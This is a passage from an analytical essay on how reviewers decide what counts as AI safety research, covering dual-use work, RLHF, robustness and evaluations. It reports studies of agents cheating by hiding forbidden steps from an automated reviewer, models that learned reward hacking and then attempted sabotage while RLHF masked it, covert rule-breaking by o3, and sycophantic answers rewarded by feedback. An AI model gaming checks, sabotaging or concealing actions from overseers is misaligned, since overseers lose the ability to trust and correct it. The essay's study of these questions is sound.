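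Later work on other benchmarks supports some of this caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell from a record of an AI agent's actions if they were unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for accuracy on safe records alone, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested. The correlation between two safety tests was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across eighteen. *Safetywashing* used more models, but they date from 2024 or earlier, and it recommends rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

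*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general capability, with capability measured by Chatbot Arena. This fits the contrast in *Safetywashing* between knowing what is ethical and behaving ethically.

The effect test also treats safety as one quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that they measure three distinct abilities. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A method that makes a model stricter therefore tends to improve one kind of safety score and worsen another, even apart from its effect on capability.

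Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or hidden backdoors because these areas lacked established benchmarks. Interpretability alone makes up more than a third of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, so a reviewer who relied on Ren and colleagues' correlations could not assess a large part of the field. A method can also add to risk without changing capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for making AI follow its operators' wishes may also help operators with bad intentions. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this danger, which it calls dual-use risk in the more usual sense of the term.

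### Should dual-use work earn credit?

The argument against crediting companies for dual-use work runs roughly as follows:

1. A review should credit a company for what it adds to safety.
2. A company adds nothing by doing what its commercial interest would have led it to do anyway.
3. Commercial interest would have led it to do its dual-use work anyway.
4. So a review should give no credit for dual-use work.

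The third premise is too strong. A company can't pursue every profitable project, so a project's profitability doesn't show that the company would have chosen it, or chosen it as early. Publication weakens the premise further, because a company that gains an advantage from a technique may well profit more by using it and keeping it secret. Portfolio reviews count publications, and a company that publishes a valuable safety technique gives its competitors something they might not otherwise have had.

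The second premise is reasonable if "adds" means "adds compared with what would have happened anyway", but the premise is false if it means that the work does no good. People who use a chatbot with fewer dangerous errors are better off, whatever the company's reasons were.

The argument then depends on the first premise, and only some readers of a review want to know how much credit a company deserves. A funder wants to know what will get done without its money. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to prefer problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and a problem that many people already work on is not neglected, even if they do it for profit. If a reviewer leaves out all the jailbreak defences that companies built for their customers, the funder sees an apparent gap and may pay for work that several companies are already doing. Commercially motivated work therefore belongs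 in a count meant for funders. IAPS sensibly counted first and considered the companies' incentives afterwards.

A funder should arguably also look at papers that no safety review would include, because much of the progress on any safety property that improves whenever models become more capable will come from them. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain after scaling. Their correlations are probably more useful for predicting which problems will shrink without safety research than for deciding which papers to count.

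A rater who asks what a company contributes beyond its commercial interest has a much better reason to exclude dual-use work. Ren and colleagues argue that companies present capability gains as safety progress to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure, and a rating creates such pressure. But the rater has to estimate what the company would have done anyway, and can't infer that from the label "dual-use". Evidence that the work went against the company's interests would help, such as a safeguard that made the product slower or a published result that embarrassed the company.

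Someone who wants to know whether AI systems are getting safer should look at the effects of research rather than the motives behind it, and should include work that nobody described as safety research.

### Ten invented papers

The company and papers in the following example are invented. The reviewer counts harms of every size, so scope plays no part, and knows how much each method changes the same model's safety and capability, each measured on a 100-point scale. A paper passes the effect test if the safety gain is larger than the capability gain. The motive test uses RAFT's question of whether the paper would probably have been written without concern about advanced AI.

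| Invented paper | Reason for writing it | Safety / capability | Subject | Motive | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training a chatbot on users' preferences | Better product | +6 / +9 | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Defence against jailbreaks | Customer complaints | +20 / 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Test for help with bioweapons | Fear of catastrophe | No method to measure | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| 4. How a model represents deception | Fear of deceptive AI | No method to measure | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
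| 5. Debate between models to help a judge | Supervising future AI | +8 / +11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Fewer false statements in search results | Better product | +10 / +12 | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Removing weapons knowledge | Fear of catastrophe | +30 / −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Step-by-step feedback for mathematics | Supervising future AI | 0 / +15 | No | Yes | No |
| 9. Faster text generation | Lower costs | 0 / +5 | No | No | No |
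| 10. More accurate confidence in sales forecasts | A business customer | +12 / +3 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **5** | **3, or up to 5** |

Depending on the test, the same company has published seven safety papers, five, or between three and five. The tests agree fully on only two papers, the ones on removing weapons knowledge and generating text faster. RAFT's actual rule requires both a safety subject and a safety motive, which four papers have. The strict effect test, which allows no capability gain, excludes the sales-forecast paper and reduces the confirmed total to two.

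The choice of test also changes which areas of research seem to be missing. The company's only robustness paper is its defence against jailbreaks. The motive test excludes it, so a funder could conclude that nobody there works on robustness. The effect test gives "unknown" for papers that evaluate or explain a model, because they have no method whose effect a reviewer could measure. Someone who treated "unknown" as "no" would conclude that the company had published no evaluation or interpretability research, although it had published one paper of each kind.

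### Automated alignment researchers

A real paper from August 2026 is harder to classify than any of these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to improve other models' behaviour. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

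For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, with access to the other agents' findings. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. If a model rose from 40% to 70% on a test, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests so that a method scored zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

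For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison.

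The paper easily passes the subject test because it is about reducing deception and similar failures. Its stated motive is that automation may speed up progress towards aligned AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which covers earlier work from April, explains that frontier models already help to develop their successors and that the company wants to know whether they can help alignment researchers as much. Someone with no concern about safety would be unlikely to choose these ten failures. Still, a company has strong commercial reasons to automate research and to make the last stages of training cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. In an early trial, agents trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. A strict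 reader of RAFT's rule could reasonably argue that Anthropic would have wanted much of this work anyway.

Under the effect test, the answer depends on whether the reviewer looks at the training methods or the system that found them. The methods improve safety scores while largely preserving general capability, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for. But the capability check rejects only methods that make a model clearly worse, so a method that also raised capability would have passed. The system is a loop of proposing, training and scoring that isn't specific to safety. Someone could replace the safety tests with capability tests, using the code that Chen and colleagues have published. TechCrunch presented the automation as the news in *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026). Nobody has measured how much the publication helps capability research,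 and the effect may be very small if other companies already have similar systems.

The benefit to safety also has limits. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading developers to become confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure. They still caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, sometimes by hiding a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, and excluded those runs. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

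A funder should count this paper as safety research, and may learn more from it than from most, because it suggests that companies will soon be able to address well-measured failures cheaply. Outside money would then do more good on failures that nobody can yet measure well, particularly since Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing and building the benchmarks. A rater could reasonably credit the training methods and the published code, and record the automation separately as something Anthropic had its own reasons to build.

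## RLHF and other training on feedback

The IAPS total depends more on whether training on feedback counts as safety research than on the decision about any other category. Delaney and colleagues placed 31 of the 80 papers under "enhancing human feedback", compared with 19 under mechanistic interpretability, the next largest category. Excluding all 31 as product development would reduce the total to 49.

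### What the category contains

In their summary, Delaney and colleagues limit the category to cases where people might struggle to give adequate feedback on a model's outputs. In their main text, they describe it more broadly as the use of human preferences to train systems to make decisions that people would approve of if they knew all the relevant details, and they name RLHF as a key technique. Ordinary RLHF fits the broader description much better, because people can usually give adequate feedback when choosing between two chatbot replies to a simple question.

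The methods range from routine RLHF, through feedback from AI systems, to speculative kinds of scalable oversight such as debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. Burns and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, had a weak model supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising future systems more capable than themselves. Iterated distillation and amplification, also speculative, starts with a person helped by many copies of a trusted, moderately capable model. This team usually does better than the person alone, so developers train a new model to imitate the team, then repeat the process with the new model.

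Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF, which bring benefits sooner and more reliably. They consider debate and amplification too undeveloped to help with current products. A funder who reads that 39% of the papers concern human feedback could therefore wrongly conclude that companies are doing enough research on debate.

When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the review on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the category included "basically any post-training paper mentioning 'align'-ing anything". Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Conmy made the point in passing while arguing that the reviewers should be equally generous towards interpretability. Oscar Delaney answered his complaints about missing papers and blog posts but didn't respond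 to this objection.

The category also includes a quite different kind of paper, one that came up in the same exchange. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. People working under time pressure also became better at checking the solutions. GPT-4o, the language model that produced a first set of labels for IAPS, had labelled the paper as interpretability, and the reviewers moved it to human feedback. The paper has little to do with tuning a chatbot for customers, but it is only one of 31, so it doesn't show how many of the others fit Conmy's description.

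Strauss and colleagues defined their alignment category even more broadly. It includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and a footnote equates alignment with post-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Papers first had to pass a two-stage screening for safety and reliability, but "alignment" was one of the keywords that got a paper through the first stage. In the second, a language model checked the result. A method that only makes a chatbot better at following instructions could plausibly pass both stages, since a model that ignores instructions is neither functional nor helpful.

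### From simulated robots to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses how to train AI systems on goals that nobody knows how to write down. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, normally a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Nobody has a good formula for scrambling an egg, for example, and a system trained on a rough one may score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper connects this problem to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. It also says that solving the problem would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning, so the work had both a safety motive and a capability motive.

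The method was an early form of RLHF in which people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated behaviour instead of written answers. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict people's choices, and it kept learning from new comparisons while the system trained on its predictions.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips, it estimates the probability that the person prefers the first as

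P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training makes people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, assuming they choose at random 10% of the time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game, but the system trained on it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of human time.

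None of these experiments measured harm, but one failure is relevant to safety because the system optimised a reward model that had captured only part of the goal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), at OpenAI, trained versions of GPT-3, a language model, first on answers that people had written and then with RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The retrained versions were also more truthful and produced less toxic text.

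*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), from Anthropic, replaced some human feedback with feedback from a model. The model being trained criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then judged which of two answers was less harmful, and the researchers used these judgments for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. The resulting assistant was less harmful and tended to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

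### The case for counting this work as safety research

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he did between 2017 and 2020. He had always expected simple versions to run into problems, because people struggle to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions and a model might behave well in training and then turn against its developers. He wanted to work on remedies such as amplification, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later.

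Christiano argues that RLHF was the groundwork for scalable oversight, because debate and amplification also need a way to train a model on a small number of expensive judgments, which RLHF provides. He recalls that Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. He also argues that researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by trying to predict them.

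RLHF also has direct benefits. Delaney and colleagues describe RLHF and training on AI feedback as reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from responding offensively, and think both may help prevent hate speech and advice on committing crimes. However, few offensive replies are large-scale harms in the IAPS sense.

Christiano's defence of RLHF doesn't extend to every later paper that uses it. He says that progress on RLHF doesn't automatically mean progress on alignment, and that researchers should justify their work by arguing that it addresses an important failure. He could make that argument in 2017, when nobody had shown that RLHF was practical with large neural networks, but a company that uses it to tune a chatbot in 2024 needs a different one.

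### The case against

One objection is that AI companies would have developed RLHF anyway, because it makes their products better. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have done the work, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if they would not have, the work was harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, though doing the work sooner may also have brought the commercial effects forward.

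The commenters also disagreed about the size of those effects. Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Another commenter found this hard to believe so soon after the release of ChatGPT. They attributed most of its success to RLHF and put its effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the easy access and the public's failure to notice earlier progress.

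Comparing two OpenAI models provides a partial test. According to the discussion, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. The test is imperfect because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models. People also use the term "RLHF" loosely. Some mean only reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others include any reinforcement learning from human ratings, which would cover both models.

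The commenter who emphasised ChatGPT cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the commenter argued from this that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a viable product. Others suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. If the commenter was right, RLHF was commercially valuable largely because it prevented bad behaviour, so the Bing example would support both the objection that RLHF served the product and the claim that it reduced harm.

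The two sides ended up closer than they began. Christiano was willing to accept that total AI investment had grown by $10 billion, or 2–5%, and guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The other commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so they don't show how much RLHF contributed.

A different objection is that RLHF may hide problems, because it rewards answers that look good to raters, including some bad ones. Strauss and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues (2023), which found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that flatters the user to a correct one. Casper and colleagues (2023) reviewed the limits of RLHF and found problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the training of the final system. They thought researchers could fix some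 of these problems within RLHF, but that others were fundamental and needed different methods.

Christiano agreed that some bad behaviour looks fine, but answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF to see what RLHF conceals. He said they can also give a model a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisor.

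More recent evidence gives the objection some support. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The models also became misaligned in other ways and sometimes attempted sabotage. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but the misalignment persisted when they worked as agents. A company that ran only the chat tests would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the misalignment.

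This objection is a stronger argument against relying on RLHF than against counting research on it as safety research. The three studies by Sharma, Casper, MacDiarmid and their colleagues are about training on feedback, and all are plainly safety research. A reviewer who excluded every paper about RLHF would also exclude the ones that reveal its weaknesses.

### Where to divide the category

A reviewer could instead divide the category paper by paper. One rule would be to keep only research on tasks whose results people can't easily judge, which is close to how the IAPS summary defines the category. Another would be to keep papers that measure harm and drop those that measure only what users prefer. A weaker rule would be to drop papers that mention safety or alignment only in the title. The table applies these rules to five of the papers described above. Not all of them are in the IAPS dataset,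 and the 2017 paper is too old for it.

| Paper | Aimed at tasks people can't easily judge? | Main outcome measured | Safety language in the title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | No | Success at games and simulated tasks | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No | Raters' preferences, with some measures of harm | No |
| Bai and colleagues, *Constitutional AI* | Partly | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Yes |
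| Burns and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy of the stronger model | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Correct solutions, and accuracy in checking them | No |

The rules about judging and about harm keep almost opposite sets of papers. A reviewer who looks for tasks that people can't judge would keep Burns and Kirchner and drop Ouyang. Looking for measured harm would keep *Constitutional AI* and possibly Ouyang, but drop Burns and Kirchner, because oversight researchers usually measure whether answers are correct. Requiring both would leave only *Constitutional AI*, and only on a generous reading.

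It makes more sense to count a paper that meets either condition and to record which one it meets. A funder could then see how much of the category concerns future oversight and how much concerns the behaviour of current chatbots. Papers that measure only users' preferences would get a separate label and stay out of the safety total. Conmy's objection seems aimed mainly at such papers.

Papers like Ouyang's would still be hard to classify, because they mainly measure which outputs people prefer but also report some results on harm. A rule that counts every paper with such a result would be easy to apply, but a company could then make any post-training paper count as safety research by adding one toxicity test. A reviewer could instead require the abstract to present reduced harm as a main finding. Ouyang's paper would arguably pass, since its abstract reports improved truthfulness and reduced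 toxicity, although it reports the result on preferences first.

Titles are a poor guide to whether a paper is safety research. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision*, by Burns and colleagues, sounds like capabilities research. Strauss and colleagues' data included an earlier version of Ouyang's work titled "Aligning language models to follow instructions", but the published title replaces "aligning" with "training". A search for "align" in titles would find only the earlier version. Checking for papers whose safety language appears only in the title helps remove, say, a paper about "aligning" an image generator with its users' tastes, but it can't recover papers the search missed.

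The data of Strauss and colleagues also lacked the published version, which they noticed had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Their citation total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research is 17,709. Adding the missing paper would raise it to about 30,700, so a decision about one RLHF paper can affect a citation count more than decisions about dozens of others.

The 2017 paper fails the rules on judging and on harm, although later work on oversight depends on it. Both rules apply only to what a paper contains, not to what it will make possible, so a review of recent papers will probably miss some groundwork. Reviewers can hardly avoid this without guessing which methods will turn out to matter.

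### Newer kinds of training

Some newer methods have no human rater in the main training loop. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, developers teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025) used this method to discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may be misleading, because the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent.

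The study measures harmful behaviour, so it counts as safety research under a rule based on harm. It arguably also counts as oversight research, since a covert action is one the model tries to hide from people. Ordinary training on rules about, for example, dangerous chemistry is less clearly oversight research, because an expert can usually tell whether an answer breaks the rule.

Reinforcement learning with automated graders is harder to classify because it serves very different purposes. For a programming task, the grader may run the model's code against tests, and for a mathematics problem it may compare the final answer with the correct one. A paper that uses such graders only to improve a model's programming meets neither condition. It could still fall into the alignment category of Strauss and colleagues if its abstract mentioned alignment, since a better programmer is more "functional".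 If the grader instead penalises help with weapons, the paper counts because its purpose is to reduce harm. The MacDiarmid study used coding graders, but it counts because the researchers measured the deception and sabotage that followed.

The August 2026 paper on automated alignment researchers also meets the harm criterion, because its tests covered failures such as deception. It does not count as oversight research, because existing benchmarks could already measure those failures.

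The category name "Enhancing human feedback" fits these papers awkwardly. If reviewers sort by whether a person supplied the feedback, they will separate two methods that both train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Sorting by algorithm would group training a model to refuse weapons requests with training it on programming exercises. Reviewers would avoid both problems by recording what the training rewards and what the researchers measured.

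## Robustness research and evaluations

Robustness and evaluation are ordinary engineering concerns as well as safety topics, because any company wants its product to work outside the laboratory and wants to know how well it works. Of the 80 papers Delaney and colleagues categorized, they placed ten under robustness and nine under safety evaluations, so nearly a quarter are in categories that could also describe quality control.

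### Four kinds of robustness

In its plainest sense, robustness means staying accurate when conditions change. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) describes Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The paper compares Whisper with an older system that did about equally well on a standard test of recorded audiobooks. Whisper made about half as many errors on other kinds of recordings, none of which were meant to fool either system. The older system had learned to transcribe little besides audiobooks.

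A system can also be robust to small adversarial changes that a person would hardly notice. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind studied which training choices help image classifiers resist such changes. Their best classifier labelled about 66% of the altered test images correctly, compared with about 60% for the best earlier one.

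The usual worry with chatbots is misuse prompts such as jailbreaks. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper on this, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025), among OpenAI's safety work. Zaremba and colleagues gave reasoning models more time to think before answering. For many kinds of attack, though with important exceptions, the share that succeeded fell towards zero as the thinking time grew. OpenAI had not trained the models against those attacks. The gain in safety came from longer reasoning, which also makes these models better at mathematics and which OpenAI was already selling.

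Goals that generalise wrongly are the robustness problem least like quality control. Shah and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, describe several cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a companion that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and lost reward. The agent still navigated well but pursued the wrong goal, which would be more dangerous in a powerful system than the incompetence of a classifier that fails on an altered image.

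### Where each scheme puts them

Delaney and colleagues define robustness broadly enough to cover all four kinds, and rely on their requirement of large-scale risk to exclude the ones that don't matter for safety. They think robustness could reduce such risks by making systems more predictable in new situations, harder for people to misuse, and harder for other AI systems to manipulate. Resistance to manipulation matters because many plans for controlling AI have one system check another's work, and the check is useless if the system being checked can manipulate the checker.

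However, Delaney and colleagues open with an example that fits the requirement badly. Facial recognition, they note, works less well for people of colour because the training data contain too few of them. That is a real failure of robustness, but elsewhere in the same review they leave out most research on this sort of harm. *Whose Safety?* has a subcategory under ethics, with 205 papers, for systems that serve some groups worse than others.

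Strauss and colleagues have no robustness category. Their testing category includes making sure models are "robust to minor changes", and their privacy and security category covers adversarial attacks and misuse. Their alignment category covers behaviour that diverges from intended goals, so Shah's paper would fit there. Since each paper gets a single label, readers cannot count the robustness papers from the published categories.

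Strauss and colleagues would never have categorized some of these papers. They looked for generative AI research by searching OpenAlex for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and Gowal's and Shah's abstracts contain none of their terms. They would probably have included Whisper, because they counted all research on OpenAI's website as generative AI, and Whisper's abstract contains "robustness", one of the words that passed a paper through their first safety screen.

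In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro classify adversarial robustness research by the type of system. They count it as reliability research for narrow vision models and as safety research for language models and agents. This rule is easy to apply, but the same defence can count as reliability research when tested on an image classifier and as safety research when tested on a chatbot. A count made this way will show robustness research growing as the field moves to language models, even if researchers keep studying the same problem.

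Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya had to use search terms to decide what counted as robustness research in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They started from DeepMind's description of robustness research, which covers distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training), adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. They searched for the last two but dropped "distributional shift" because so many areas of machine learning use the term. This was a sensible way to avoid thousands of irrelevant papers, but it means CSET's robustness total will mostly miss work on changed conditions, and a reader could wrongly conclude that researchers neglect it.

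The motive test in RAFT should exclude most papers on adversarial examples, but the bibliography behind it shows how hard it is to exclude them consistently. A commenter on Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) objected that it listed DeepMind's adversarial robustness papers fairly comprehensively but ignored such work in general. The commenter argued that if papers by Wong and Cohen, who worked elsewhere, did not qualify, then about half of the DeepMind papers should also be removed, since they covered almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to Wong's.

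The likely cause is how Riedel and Deibel collected papers. According to the documentation in RAFT, they asked safety organisations what their employees had written, emailed some authors and searched Google Scholar. A company that counts as a safety organisation can therefore get credit for papers that a university would not. This flaw is small in a bibliography but would be serious in a comparison of companies with universities.

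The table applies the four sets of rules to the four papers. It ignores publication dates, because the papers by Gowal and Zaremba fall outside the period that Delaney and colleagues covered. The entries are interpretations of the written rules, and the reviewers may have decided differently.

| Paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *Whose Safety?* | RAFT rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
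| Radford (Whisper): changed conditions | Out | Testing, if it passes the second screen | Reliability or general machine learning | Out |
| Gowal: small adversarial changes | Doubtful | Security, but the search would miss it | Reliability | Out |
| Zaremba: attacks including misuse prompts | In, as robustness | Security | Safety | Doubtful |
| Shah: wrong goals | In, as robustness | Alignment, but the search would miss it | Safety | In |

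Only the paper on wrong goals counts as safety research under all four definitions, but one search would have missed it. Zaremba's paper may not count under RAFT because OpenAI would want its products to resist attacks even if no one feared transformative AI.

Better transcription by Whisper can be an ordinary product improvement or a way to prevent harm, depending on where it is used. Hospitals have used tools built on Whisper to transcribe consultations, and *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts examined. A reviewer with a broad scope has good reason to count a paper that reduces such errors. Because the technique is the same in both settings, a list of techniques can't determine whether the paper counts. It would be better to ask what harm would result if the system failed in the way the paper studies, and whether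 the review covers that harm.

A low count of robustness papers is also weak evidence that companies neglect robustness. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies are especially likely to withhold this research, because publishing a defence may help the people it is meant to stop. That concern is relevant to research on resisting misuse prompts, but hardly applies to research on the robustness of Whisper, a speech recognition model. If they are right, published research will overrepresent the kinds of robustness work that most resemble quality control.

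### Four kinds of evaluation

Delaney and colleagues count evaluations as safety research if they test for dangerous capabilities or tendencies. For example, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning (whether it could reason about and modify itself). Anthropic and OpenAI tested for tendencies in 2025, when they evaluated each other's models for misaligned behaviour.

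The same category excludes general performance benchmarks, such as OpenAI's HumanEval (2021), a set of 164 programming problems. HumanEval does not measure harm, although a model that programs well may also be better at cyberattacks. The category also excludes studies of how people use deployed models, such as Anthropic's Clio, by Tamkin and colleagues (2024), which summarises patterns in people's conversations with Claude while protecting their privacy. Delaney and colleagues also exclude tests of released models, but they recognise that such tests can still be valuable, since new misuse techniques or new laboratory tools may make an old model more dangerous.

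Strauss and colleagues include far more. Their testing category covers "performance benchmarking", auditing, and the assessment of capabilities, risks, behaviours and flaws. HumanEval and Phuong's paper would both fit. The keywords in their first screen also included "evaluation", "benchmarking" and "testing", and most machine-learning abstracts contain at least one of these. The number of ordinary benchmarks that remained therefore depended on the language model that ran the second screen. A large total in this category could mean that companies do a lot of testing for danger, or that they publish many benchmarks.

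Evaluations make up about 5% of the conference safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, compared with 11% of the IAPS papers. Of these 115 conference papers, 91 evaluate harm and trustworthiness, 13 concern auditing, and 11 test for dangerous capabilities. *Whose Safety?* puts them in a broader group, called threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations, which is 11.9% of its safety papers. But 124 of the 259 papers in that group are on safeguards, which are not evaluations. The true share of evaluations is probably higher than 5%, because Silva and Oduro left out conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where much evaluation work appears.

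The shares of safety research attributed to robustness and to evaluation depend on where red-teaming is counted, because it is a way of evaluating a model and usually tests its robustness. *Whose Safety?* groups its 422 red-teaming papers with 127 on adversarial robustness, which makes robustness and defence 25% of safety research. Counting the red-teaming papers as evaluation instead would reduce robustness and defence to 6% and raise evaluation from 5% to about 25%.

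Google DeepMind's organisation doesn't match the reviewers' categories either. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one team handles threat models, evaluations and the company's safety framework, while a team on loss of control handles alignment evaluations. Resistance to jailbreaks is grouped with refusal training and account bans. That grouping makes sense for a company, because people who study jailbreaks and people who ban accounts are trying to stop the same users. The division of evaluations between teams shows that evaluations can serve several different purposes.

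### How much testing concerns deployed systems?

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly concentrate on pre-deployment research, with alignment and testing as their two main examples. The testing example depends on most testing papers being about models before release. To support this, they estimate in a footnote that only around 15–35% of testing and evaluation papers deal substantively with post-deployment issues.

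Strauss and colleagues got the figure by asking OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to analyse the papers. The OpenAI model supplied its own definition of post-deployment work, which covered records of systems in real use, user studies and live monitoring. Both models searched titles and abstracts for words and combinations of words. Both left a large portion of the papers unclassified, and Claude put most of those under pre-deployment only "when pushed". Strauss and colleagues link to the chats but do not report that a person checked the classifications.

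Unclassified papers can greatly change the estimated share of post-deployment work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model labels 20 of 100 papers as post-deployment and 40 as pre-deployment, and leaves 40 unlabelled. Post-deployment work is then 20% of all the papers, or 33% of the labelled ones. If every unlabelled paper were post-deployment, it would be 60%. So a range based on two models' labels can be much narrower than the real uncertainty.

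The definition could also misclassify papers in both directions. Researchers can run a user study on an unreleased model, and they can study a failure in a released product without using words like "monitoring". According to the footnote, the split was "roughly even between pre- and post-deployment" for academic and corporate research. Read literally, that contradicts the 15–35% figure. Strauss and colleagues may have meant that companies and universities had similar shares.

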